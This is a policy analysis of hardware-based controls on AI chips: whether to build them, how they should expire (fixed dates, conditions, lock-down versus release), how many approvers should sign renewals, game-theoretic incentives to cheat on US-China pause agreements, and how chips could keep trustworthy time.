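A sponsor who names a substitute for a chip control has already decided that the control should end. That decision needs its own argument before engineers design any hardware. Major chip changes take two to three years from concept to validation, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, so a government that chooses badly can't correct the mistake quickly. The government could refuse to build the control, give it a fixed end, tie its end to a condition, make it permanent, or build one that reports without restricting anything.

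### Not building it

Nvidia publicly opposes building any control that can disable a chip remotely. Reber calls such a switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. If he is right, an expiry date in a statute would offer little protection, because attackers could exploit the flaw for as long as the chip ran.

Castro adds an economic objection in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. Controls would make American chips more expensive, and foreign customers would worry that Washington could shut down their computers. Castro points out that American officials similarly worry that China could shut down the cranes in US ports.

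Cost is a weak objection to a simple location check. CSIS estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, whereas designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. Compliance staff would add to the cost. Distrust is a bigger problem, but refusing to build a control doesn't necessarily prevent it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, and no law required the company to include one.

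Reber objects to hardwired switches but approves of software that runs "with the user's knowledge and consent". Nvidia's new location checks for some overseas cloud companies don't flatly contradict that position, but consent means less when customers must give it to buy the chips.

Aarne and Petrie argue that a government that takes the danger seriously would seek some form of oversight even if it rejected a chip control, and that flexHEGs could make this oversight more private and less one-sided. Their argument assumes that the chip control would replace something harsher. In Congress, a sales ban and a tracking requirement are heading for the same defence bill, so the tracking requirement may be added to the ban instead of replacing it.

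In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) propose controlling computing in advance only where the possible harm is too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards. This test would rule out many controls, but not all of them.

### Setting a fixed end

The main argument for a fixed end date is that controls tend to persist, and a date at least forces their supporters to defend them again. Everyone can also tell when a date has arrived. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares ways to end a treaty that limits the computation used to train AI. He rates a fixed time limit high for verifiability and precedent but low for accuracy, because AI may be no safer to develop when the date comes. A fixed date would also let companies time their lobbying.

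The duration of a control needs careful wording. The proposed ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China has a minimum term but no maximum, which reassures people who want the ban but doesn't establish when it will end.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review, at least once a year, whether their thresholds and lists of controlled chips still make sense and whether the controls are achieving their goals. US law on dangerous pathogens already requires officials to review the controlled list at least every two years. Regulators could use such a review to loosen a control that has become pointless, but they could also use it to tighten one that has become too weak. American presidents have also shown that a yearly renewal can take little effort. A review would limit a chip control more reliably if the control lapsed unless the reviewers published evidence that it still worked.

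### Tying the end to a condition

Many proposals for an AI pause would have it last until a condition is met. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to put such a ban into practice. The treaty would prohibit the largest training runs and move large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities until researchers had solved the critical safety problems, which might take decades.

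*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes its "Compute Pause Button" as a temporary halt to training above a certain amount of computation. An expert panel would regularly revise the limit, and most revisions would presumably lower it because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario called Plan A. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments.

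Ending a control when a condition is met can track the danger better than ending it on a set date, but someone has to certify that the condition has been met. A government that holds the power can decline to certify, as Britain's did after the Second World War. If every party to a treaty must agree, any one of them can prolong the control for its own advantage. An independent council of experts avoids both problems, but Finke thinks it would make states less willing to sign, because the experts might be more cautious than the governments or worry about different risks.

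A badly chosen condition can also let the wrong party decide when a control ends. If a treaty ends only when a particular state has joined a shared AI project, that state decides when the treaty ends. If it ends after a period without serious AI incidents, anyone who wants to prolong it can do so by causing an incident.

A precise technical test would leave less to argue about, but it can make a system seem safer than it is. Finke describes an evaluation in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that had certified the system after the first trial would have lifted the control based on a result that the public challenge soon overturned.

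Finke recommends combining an end date with a condition. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out what safety conditions should apply before the limits rose. The states would then have to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The five-year limit is the most useful part for anyone worried about permanence, because it stops a deadlocked organisation from prolonging the control by failing to decide. Negotiators would have little precedent for setting the conditions, since none of the treaties Finke surveys, which include the START nuclear treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, specifies how to tell when its purpose has been achieved.

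### Making it last

Some people think that certain kinds of AI will always be too dangerous to build. If they are right, the control should have no end date. International law allows such an agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no provision for ending or withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it.

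An end date also encourages waiting and stockpiling. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use the time before expiry to prepare. In Gan's model of a pause, installed computing power doubles every six months even though nobody is training better AI models. If that rate held for the five years of Plan A's pause, installed computing power would be about a thousand times greater by the restart.

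Aarne and Petrie see lasting rulesets as a source of stability because no state could suddenly abandon a ruleset it could not rewrite alone. A state with its own chip factories could still leave by making uncontrolled chips, but this would take time, and the other states could react.

A lasting control may stop working long before the danger has passed. Sastry and colleagues point out that developers need less hardware each year to reach a given level of AI capability. Some dangerous capabilities will therefore become available on computers too ordinary to control, and they want society to use the time before then to build defences. A permanent control on advanced chips could eventually do little about the original danger while still giving whoever administers it power over everyone who uses those chips.

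A lasting pause between rivals also gets harder to monitor over time, at least in a model by the economist Gan. Suppose the leading country and its closest follower both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. As the pause goes on, the leader has less time to notice and respond, so both countries must pay for more intensive monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving its price extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the countries never agree to pause. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the trend means that a lasting pause would need monitoring that kept getting cheaper, or a limit on the number of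 chips.

### How an end date changes the incentive to cheat

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rival states would keep an agreement on AI. Keeping it is worth 1 to each of them. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and they race. Winning the race is worth U(W), and losing is worth nothing. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, which is also worth nothing to either side. P(W|D) is the chance that the first to cheat, or defect, goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

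U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Since 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35, the agreement holds while the first cheater's chance of winning is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much states value winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56 per cent.

These inputs are uncertain. The 10 per cent is adjusted from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and the 1.5 is a judgement. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.2, the limit would be about 70 per cent. A state far enough ahead might also never sign. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would value the race at 1.08 and refuse to sign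 unless it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent or its rival offered concessions.

Aarne and Petrie don't apply the model to an agreement with a known final date, so the following is an inference from their numbers. If the two states will race from level positions once the agreement ends, each expects a payoff of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.675. On the last day, staying in the agreement is therefore worth 0.675 instead of 1, and a state gains by cheating if that raises its chance of winning even slightly above 50 per cent. The risk of catastrophe no longer deters either state from cheating, because the race will happen anyway.

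The temptation to cheat begins well before an agreement's last day. In this example, the value of staying in a five-year agreement falls steadily from 1 to 0.675 over its term. Each month of undetected cheating adds one percentage point to an even chance of winning, and the head start ends when the rival detects the cheating or the agreement expires. The one-point figure is invented to show how these factors interact.

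| Months left | Chance of winning above which cheating pays | Cheater's chance if detection takes six months | Cheater's chance if detection takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 74.1% | 56% | 51% |
| 30 | 62.0% | 56% | 51% |
| 12 | 54.8% | 56% | 51% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 50.4% | 51% | 51% |

If cheating takes six months to detect, it would never be worthwhile under an open-ended agreement, because 56 per cent is well below 74. Under the five-year agreement, it becomes worthwhile in roughly the last 15 months. Each state can work this out and may want to cheat before the other does, which would make cheating start earlier. If detection takes one month, cheating is worthwhile only in about the last two and a half months.

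Gan's model gives some reason to worry less about the very end of a pause. In the model, a cheater succeeds by overtaking the leader while the leader is still paused, and late in the pause there isn't enough time to do that. In the version with half-price monitoring, this applies to roughly the last four months of a three-year pause. Those months are therefore safe only if a head start must be decisive to be worth having.

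Expectations about what will happen after the end date matter as much as the date itself. If both states thought there was an 80 per cent chance of renewal, staying in would be worth 0.935 on the last day, and cheating would be worthwhile only above 69 per cent. So the tendency of temporary controls to persist, though bad for chip owners, would make an agreement between rivals safer in its final months. An agreement that everybody expects to end is more dangerous, but negotiators could reduce the danger by raising the limits in steps, as Finke suggests, so that no single day starts a race.

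### Verifying without enforcing

A control that only verifies might avoid much of this argument. Aarne and Petrie say that it would not give governments "any additional directly restrictive capability". The user knows what the chip's signed statements contain and can refuse to provide them. Other states would respond to a refusal or violation by conventional means, or by leaving the agreement themselves.

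They also think this kind of agreement would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. A state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once, because its own chips are unrestricted, and this keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to 50 per cent. If the chips did enforce rules, a state that had secretly found a way around them would be racing against rivals whose chips were still restricted.

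The claim about coercion holds for the chip alone, but it is weaker once we consider what happens to an owner who refuses to report. Castro describes a proposal from the Center for a New American Security under which such owners could lose the licences that keep their chips running. A vendor could get a similar result by withholding updates or refusing future sales. The reports are also useful for coercion. According to Rehman, the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which would help it decide whom to cut off. Aarne and Petrie reply that governments intent on surveillance already find it easy.

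Verification can also grow into enforcement. According to CSIS's account of the original bill, the further mechanisms that the Act lets the government require later might include slowing chips down. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, responds that the bill forbids this, quoting a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause is a real safeguard, but it only governs how to read this Act, so it wouldn't stop a later law from requiring a kill switch or a vendor from adding one.

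The chip's designers determine whether the hardware could be used to enforce that later law. A flexHEG's guarantee processor sits in the path of the chip's data, so new firmware could change its function from reporting to blocking. To rule this out, designers would have to give the processor a copy of the data and no means of interrupting the original. Without that separation, "verification only" would be a policy that a firmware update could change.

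Verification also has a safety drawback because it can't stop a violation in progress. If the agreement collapses, both sides can use their many unrestricted chips to start a very fast race. Aarne and Petrie accept that verification would not be enough if a brief violation could do catastrophic harm or win a decisive advantage. In April 2025 they thought this implausible, because near-real-time checks might leave a violator only hours to complete the decisive step. AI has advanced a lot since then, so anyone relying on that judgement should reassess it.

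### Facts that should change the choice

Much of the disagreement turns on facts that a government could investigate before it commits to a design.

| If this is true | The case is stronger for |
|---|---|
| Buyers can easily get comparable chips without the control | Not building it |
| The danger comes from one negotiation or conflict with a recognisable end | A fixed end |
| Rivals trust the same certifier and accept the same test | A condition, with a final date in case of deadlock |
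| Cheating would take many months to detect, and a race would follow the end | A lasting agreement, or limits that rise in steps |
| A violation could do irreversible harm before anyone responded | Enforcement on the chip |
| Inspectors can detect violations within days, and states can respond in time | Verification only |
| Ordinary computers can already produce the dangerous capability | Ending the control, or not building it |

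The location checks that Congress is considering would work best as verification only, with a fixed end date. Finding smuggled chips doesn't require the power to switch them off, and unlike the end of a pause, the end of the checks wouldn't free two rivals to resume work on the same day. Smugglers could store chips until the checks expired, but the chips would lose much of their value in storage.

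An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development would need a different design. Ending it when a condition is met would work better than relying on a date alone, provided that neither government controls who certifies that the condition has been met. The agreement should still have a final date, so that deadlock can't make it permanent, and inspections should become more frequent as that date approaches. If inspectors couldn't detect cheating within a month or two, the negotiators should settle what will replace the agreement before they announce when it ends.

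## Choosing what the chip does when its rules expire

A law with a sunset clause stops binding people when it expires, but a flexHEG whose ruleset expires stops working or falls back to a baseline ruleset. Its owner then has less freedom than before and a strong reason to accept whatever rules come next. A sponsor can therefore truthfully say that a chip's rules "expire every three months" even if the control never ends.

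Lauenroth argues that a sunset clause changes who has to win a vote. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) recounts that Elbridge Gerry made the same argument in the first US Congress to defend an expiry date for a tax on imports. The designers of a chip control must also choose what happens if nobody acts.

### Lock-down and release compared

A chip with lock-down at expiry stops or restricts itself when its rules run out, while a chip with release at expiry then works without restrictions.

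| What the chip does at expiry | Who must act to keep the control | Who must act to keep chips working | Who gains from delay | If negotiations fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks down | Nobody | The approvers | Approvers who can best do without the chips | Chips stop |
| Falls back to a baseline ruleset | Nobody | The approvers, except for work the baseline allows | The same approvers, with less leverage | Large-scale work stops |
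| Releases itself | The approvers | Nobody | Owners, and states that want the control gone | The control ends |

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the purest form of lock-down, an off-switch built into the AI chip. Thousands of tiny circuits would each do some essential part of the chip's work and keep a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises when the circuit receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation. The circuit stops working whenever its allowance is zero.

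Such a chip can't keep working without the authority that licenses it. Petrie lists destroying the signing keys as an attack that would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places. The authority can't remove the licence check before destroying the keys, as it safely could with other operating licences, because the key that verifies licences is part of the circuit. Even an enormous licence would last only until the next restart. To end this control, the authority would apparently have to publish its private keys so that owners could sign their own licences.

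*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a milder scheme from the research organisation RAND, which would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired. For training large models, this is hardly milder, because a one-month run would take more than eight years.

Some people want lock-down for this reason. The "pause button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose depends on lock-down, because governments could halt AI development by declining to renew the chips' licences. If the danger is severe and nobody can agree that it has passed, it makes sense for the chips to stay off. But Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets someone else disable their chips remotely, and says hardware off-switches still need research and development.

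The UN Security Council, where each of five permanent members has a veto, has used both kinds of default. The panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea needed regular renewal, so Russia could end it with one veto in 2024, as Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Russia's veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel* (2024) reports. The sanctions had no expiry date and stayed in force. Under the Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, if a party to the nuclear deal reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto", according to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*. Britain, France and Germany invoked the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections.

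### Owners who ignore a renewal

Release at expiry has a technical problem that sunset clauses don't have. A renewed law applies even to people who haven't read it, but a chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip. If the control lifts unless the chip receives a renewal, the owner will block the renewal. The chip could instead stay restricted until it receives a signed message from the approvers that the control was *not* renewed. But then the control would continue until the approvers acted, so it would no longer end by default.

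One solution is to combine short licences with a distant final date. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes licences that specify the oldest firmware a chip may run, so owners have to update the firmware to get a new licence. Licences could carry the control's final date in the same way. Suppose chips need a new licence every three months and will unlock permanently on 1 January 2032. If the approvers vote to extend the control to 2034, the next licence carries the new date. An owner who refuses that licence loses the use of the chips until they unlock in 2032.

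The vote has to come well before the final date. Once an owner has a licence that lasts until the end of 2031, they can ignore anything the approvers decide afterwards. Owners could also switch their chips off and wait, losing little computing if only a few weeks remain. If the vote came a year ahead, owners who did this would lose most of a year's computing. A simpler option is a final date that nobody can extend for existing chips, so that any renewal applies only to new ones. Either way, the chip needs a clock that its owner can't move forward and the approvers can't delay.

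### Who signs, and for how long

The basic flexHEG configuration in Aarne and Petrie has three features, each of which can fail: every approver must sign each new ruleset, each ruleset lasts perhaps three months, and if the approvers can't agree on a replacement, a majority of them can extend the current one.

Each update sets its own lifetime. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the earliest versions, so that bugs get fixed quickly, and longer periods once the firmware is stable. They would shorten the lifetime again if AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision. Owners can ignore a new rule until their current licence expires, so a short lifetime limits the delay. But it also means frequent work for data centres, especially those that keep their chips off the internet. Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way links that let licences in and no data out. These would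 reduce the work, but chips with a three-month lifetime would still shut down within three months if their licences weren't renewed.

Requiring every approver's signature protects owners from rules that serve one government's interests. But it also lets the approver least worried about a danger block any rule against it. In the worst case, talks break down and every chip locks. Aarne and Petrie worry particularly about a state that has secretly broken the controls on its own chips, because it could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign anything.

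Requiring a supermajority removes the single veto but lets the other approvers combine against one state, for example with a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly there. Major powers would foresee this and demand enough votes to block new rules. If a new rule needs four of five votes, a state that holds two can again veto it alone.

Extensions are meant to keep the chips from locking if the approvers deadlock. In the simplest version, one approver's signature is enough, but this allows cheating. If all the approvers agreed on stricter rules after a new danger appeared, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in its own data centres. Other states could have its chips attest which firmware they run, but it could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest holding each approver's key inside a guarantee processor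 that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting ones. How that would work is still a research question. Requiring a majority makes secret extensions harder, but if there are only three approvers, any two can threaten to let the chips lock unless the third gives way.

Negotiators might also accept the deadlock. They could argue that AI development affects everyone and so should proceed only while every major power consents. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more workable if chips that only run existing models could keep operating under a baseline ruleset while research chips stopped.

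### Limits on what the approvers can do

A baseline ruleset limits what the approvers can threaten to take away. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It might always allow small clusters of chips to run anything, and let larger ones run particular models that authorities have approved as safe. But the guarantee has to be irrevocable, so nobody could force owners to install a fix for a loophole in it, and a model that looked safe when it was approved might turn out to be dangerous. The level is also hard to set, since a generous baseline leaves little for the rules to control and a meagre one protects hardly anybody. A chip that stays on the baseline for the rest of its life is permanently restricted, so falling back to it doesn't end the controls.

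Rules that limit future rules would help more, but the flexHEG designers doubt that early versions could enforce them. The update process that Petrie and Aarne describe can change who has to approve the next update, so the approvers could promise release in 2032 and later sign an update that deletes the promise. A final date may be one of the easier things to protect, though, because a chip can detect an update that would move its release date later by comparing two numbers, whereas a "backdoor" is hard to define formally. No update could be allowed to change the code that makes the comparison, so a mistake in it would be permanent.

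Another option is a ratchet that allows rules only to loosen, the reverse of the ratchet that Higgs saw in government power. The simplest way to build one is to make updates voluntary, since owners will install only those that give them more freedom. But the approvers then can't tighten the rules in response to a new danger, or make anyone install a security fix. The initial rules would therefore have to be very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine this happening after a serious AI incident, with a ban on all large workloads and exceptions added over time. Even that might not be strict enough for long, because better algorithms could make work below the limit dangerous too. The risk for owners is that nobody has to loosen the rules, so the strict first version stays if the approvers lose interest.

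Binding commitments by owners are the only one of these options in which the restriction ends by default, after a fixed period, unless the owner commits again. Rivals who rely on each other's commitments therefore risk one side's lapsing while the other side is still bound. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each side promise to renew some time before expiry, so that a failure to renew gives the other side warning. Rivals who each want the other to go first could take turns, committing a few chips at a time. But as with Fleet Intelligence, a commitment is hardly voluntary if customers must make it to buy the chips.

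### How likely five approvers are to renew

The number of signatures needed for renewal strongly affects how long a control with release at expiry will last. Suppose that five approvers vote every three months, and each is independently willing to renew with probability 0.7. If any one of them can renew the control, it ends only when all five refuse, so its chance of surviving each vote is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent. If a majority must sign, the control survives when at least three are willing, which has a probability of 84 per cent. If all five must sign, the probability falls to 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent.

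Lasting three years under quarterly votes requires twelve renewals in a row. If the votes are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the single-vote chance raised to the twelfth power. The figures in the last two columns are calculated without assuming independence.

| Signatures needed | One vote | Twelve independent votes | Twelve votes in a shared political climate | Twelve votes if no approver changes its mind |
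|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 97% | 84% | 99.8% |
| Three of five | 84% | 12% | 45% | 84% |
| Four of five | 53% | 0.05% | 18% | 53% |
| All five | 17% | About 1 in 2 billion | 0.1% | 17% |

In the shared climate, the whole three years are equally likely to be tense or calm. Each approver renews with probability 0.9 if they are tense and 0.5 if they are calm, so the average is still 0.7. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the independence assumption matters. Under majority rule, the control's chance of lasting three years rises from 12 to 45 per cent, although each approver's average chance of renewing is unchanged. If any one approver can renew the control, its chance of lasting falls, because all five are now more likely to decline to renew at the same time.

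Real votes are correlated over time. Britain's Parliament kept renewing the Prevention of Terrorism Act for about 25 years. If each renewal had independently had an 84 per cent chance of passing, the chance of twenty in a row would have been about 3 per cent. Legislators who renewed the Act one year mostly had the same reasons to renew it the next.

Votes also depend on disputes unrelated to the control. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* reports that Russia privately threatened to veto the 2023 renewal of sanctions on Al-Shabaab, an Islamist group in Somalia, unless Britain removed a short reference to Eritrea. Similar wording had appeared every year since 2009 without strong Russian objections, but Eritrea had begun to side with Russia in UN votes on Ukraine. In August 2023 Russia alone blocked the renewal of sanctions on Mali. A quarrel between two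 approvers could also end a chip control that both still thought useful. Or an approver might agree to renew in exchange for a concession on another issue, which would make renewal under a unanimity rule more likely than the table suggests.

If all five approvers always voted together, the control would have a 70 per cent chance of surviving a vote, however many votes renewal required. Five close allies could vote together almost as consistently. An owner judging a promise that "four of five governments must agree to renew" should therefore consider who the five are as well as how many must agree.

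Under lock-down at expiry, the same figures give the chance that the *chips* keep running. If all five approvers had to sign, there would be an 83 per cent chance of a shutdown at the first vote. That risk helps explain why Aarne and Petrie want extensions to need fewer signatures than new rules. But if a designer used the same arrangement for a control with release at expiry, a single approver might be able to keep the control going almost indefinitely. If one signature were enough and votes were independent, the control would have a 91 per cent chance of surviving all 40 quarterly renewals over ten years.

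### Separate thresholds for running and renewing

A temporary control should therefore make it easy to keep chips running until the final date and hard to move that date. Petrie and Aarne allow different kinds of update to require different numbers of signatures, so a routine licence might need only one approver, while postponing the final date might need all five. If licences were this easy to issue, old rules could still be used in secret, so the other approvers would need a way to check which rules each chip was running.

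Votes on the final date should probably be rare. Frequent votes give a control more chances to end only if the approvers reconsider it each time. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* (Jones and Quandt) finds that sunset laws work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is an active choice. Its evidence is about economic effects in American states, so it may not carry over to security controls, but a quarterly vote seems likely to become a habit anywhere. One vote every few years, with a published case for renewal, would be harder to treat as routine.

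Release is the better default for a location check on exported chips, because ending the check a year too early would do little harm. Release is safer for an agreement between rivals to limit AI development if the limits have already risen in steps, as Finke suggests. If the negotiators choose lock-down, they should tell owners that the control will not end unless the approvers agree to end it.

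## Giving the chip a clock that both sides can trust

If a control ends on 1 January 2032, the chip needs a way to determine when that day has come. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough. It is off by about 20 parts per million, or around 10.5 minutes a year, so after five years the control would end less than an hour early or late. The harder problem is that the chip's owner and the authority behind the control may each want the clock to be wrong.

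### Who gains from a wrong clock

| Error | Lock-down at expiry | Release at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or stopped clock | The owner gains, because a licence lasts longer | The authority gains, because the control lasts longer |
| Fast clock | The authority gains, because the owner needs a new licence sooner | The owner gains, because the control ends early |

A stalled clock is an especially convenient way to extend a control, since it needs no vote and no announcement.

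The two sides can also interfere with the clock in different ways. The owner can cut the chip's power and block its messages. The authority, or a vendor acting for it, holds the keys that sign firmware, so it could use a signed update to reset the clock. Sealing the clock in an enclosure protects it from the owner but not from such an update.

A design that combines short licences with a distant final date gives the owner reasons to tamper with the clock in both directions. Slowing it would make each licence last longer, and speeding it up would bring the final date closer. Speeding it up is the more serious risk because the owner only has to get the clock past the final date once, whereas stretching a licence means holding the clock back for as long as they use the chip.

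To postpone a five-year end date by a month, someone would have to make the clock run about 1.6 per cent slow, which is some 800 times its normal error. Even a crude second clock would reveal tampering that large.

### A clock and a counter inside the chip

Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the design goals for a flexHEG. The enclosure may need a battery anyway, to keep its tamper sensors working when someone cuts the power, and the same battery could keep a clock running without external power or a network. But if the battery dies, perhaps after years in a warehouse, the clock restarts with no record of how long it was off. Someone then has to set it, and whoever is allowed to do that controls the end date.

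A counter that only goes up limits the damage. Many chips already have one that records the oldest firmware version they may run, so that owners can't go back to an earlier one. A similar counter could record the latest date that the chip has confirmed. If the chip wrote one eFuse a month, it would use 60 in five years. Existing chips might have enough. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, guesses that they have tens or hundreds of unused eFuses.

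The counter keeps its value through a power cut and needs no battery, but it doesn't measure time. If a chip goes into storage in March 2028 and comes out in 2031, the counter shows only that the date is March 2028 or later.

It also makes some errors permanent. If a false message moves the counter to 2035, nobody can move it back. The control then ends under release at expiry, while every licence the owner holds looks out of date under lock-down. A chip should therefore require strong evidence before it accepts a large jump forward.

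### Time signed by rival parties

A chip can get that evidence from outside servers that sign the time. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes an experimental protocol for this. The chip sends a server a fresh random number, and the server signs a reply containing the time, its margin of error and a value derived from that number. The owner can't pass off an old reply as a new one, because it wouldn't match the new number. They could still delay a genuine reply, so the chip rejects any that takes too long.

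The protocol also catches servers that give the wrong time. The chip queries at least three servers in turn, run by different parties, and builds each new request from the previous reply, which proves the order of the replies. Suppose server A is a year slow and server B is correct. A replies with a date in 2030, then B replies with a date in 2031. Those dates are in the right order, so the error isn't visible yet. But when the chip repeats the sequence, A's second reply comes after B's and has an earlier date. Anyone can check the signed replies and confirm that at least one server was wrong, though they can't tell which one from the contradiction alone.

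Rival parties make good signers because they want opposite errors. Under release at expiry, the authority might want its server to run slow, while the owner's government might want its server to run fast. Suppose a chip accepts a time only if three of five servers agree on it, and that the United States and an ally run two, China and an ally run two, and a neutral body runs the fifth. Neither pair can fake a date without outside help. Neither pair can stall the clock by switching off its servers, as long as the other three give the correct time. If there were only three servers and the chip required all of them, any one government could keep the control going by withholding its server's response.

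Public servers that many people already use would be better than servers built for the control. Roughtime requests don't identify the sender, so an authority would find it hard to give controlled chips a false time without giving it to everyone else too.

A trusted clock is easier to build for release at expiry than for lock-down. To keep running under lock-down, a chip needs proof that its licence has not yet run out, and only a recent reply from the servers can give that. To release itself, it needs proof that the final date has passed, and that proof stays valid. Somebody could save replies from enough of the servers on 2 January 2032 and use them to release a chip found in a warehouse in 2040. Owners could also carry the saved replies into a data centre with no internet connection. For this to work, the chip must accept replies to other people's requests and must still hold the servers'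 public keys.

A chip that has confirmed the time once can also check later claims against its own clock. In Ladd and Dansarie's formula, the uncertainty after *d* seconds is the original measurement error plus *d* times the clock's maximum rate of drift. If a reply was accurate to 10 seconds and the clock drifts by at most 20 parts per million, the uncertainty after a year offline is about 640 seconds either way. The chip can then reject a message that puts the date three weeks ahead, as long as the clock's battery hasn't died.

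Roughtime is unfinished, and in April 2026 it was awaiting publication as an experimental document. A quantum computer could break its signatures, which is a serious weakness in a protocol that may have to work for ten years. Ladd and Dansarie also don't specify who maintains the list of trusted servers or who judges reports of false times, though they call both essential for security. Anyone who could replace the list in a chip's firmware could choose the date, so changing the list should require signatures from both sides.

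### Counting operations instead of days

Chips can track running time instead of calendar time. Petrie's 2024 design, called offline licensing, counts clock cycles, the steady ticks that pace a processor's work. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is just under a week of running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been on.

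The method depends on an accurate meter and a secure record of which licences the owner has used. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree, which would also penalise an honest owner whose meter is faulty. The unused part of a licence also disappears whenever the chip powers off, because saving it would require rewritable memory that outsiders can't alter. An owner could therefore lose almost a week's allowance in a power cut, and the chip would need another licence before it could resume.

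A chip with no secure memory for recording used licences can send the regulator a fresh request each time it starts, but then it can't restart while the regulator is unreachable. Petrie's later off-switch design has the same weakness, because its allowance resets to zero at every restart. To cover network failures while the chips are running, he suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

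Counting also lets owners stockpile licences if they expect the regulator to stop issuing them, because a chip on a shelf uses none of its allowance. Petrie proposes issuing new licences only after the chip attests that its owner has used the old ones.

Cycle counts work tolerably for short licences but badly for a final end date. If a control ended after five years' worth of cycles, an owner could hardly cheat by speeding up the count, because the chip would have to run them all. But a chip that runs half the time would stay under the control for ten years, and a chip kept in storage would never be released.

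| Source of time | What it depends on | After a power cut | After long storage | Without a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery clock | Factory setting, battery and enclosure | Keeps time | Keeps time until the battery dies | Keeps time |
| One-way counter | Whatever supplies the dates it records | Keeps the last date | Keeps the last date | Needs another clock to advance |
| Signed time | Enough honest servers, and the security of their keys | Recovers on contact | Recovers if the chip's list of keys is still valid | Saved replies can prove that a date has passed |
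| Cycle count | The meter and the record of used licences | Loses the unused allowance | Does not advance | Runs until the stored licences are used up |

A control with release at expiry could use the first three together. The battery clock would time the licences, the counter would prevent anyone from turning the date back, and signed replies would prove that the final date had come. The battery clock could also release the chip on its own six months after the final date, in case too few servers were still responding. An owner who broke into the enclosure could trigger this release early by moving the clock forward, but they could probably defeat the guarantee processor as well.

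### What devices did when their certificates expired

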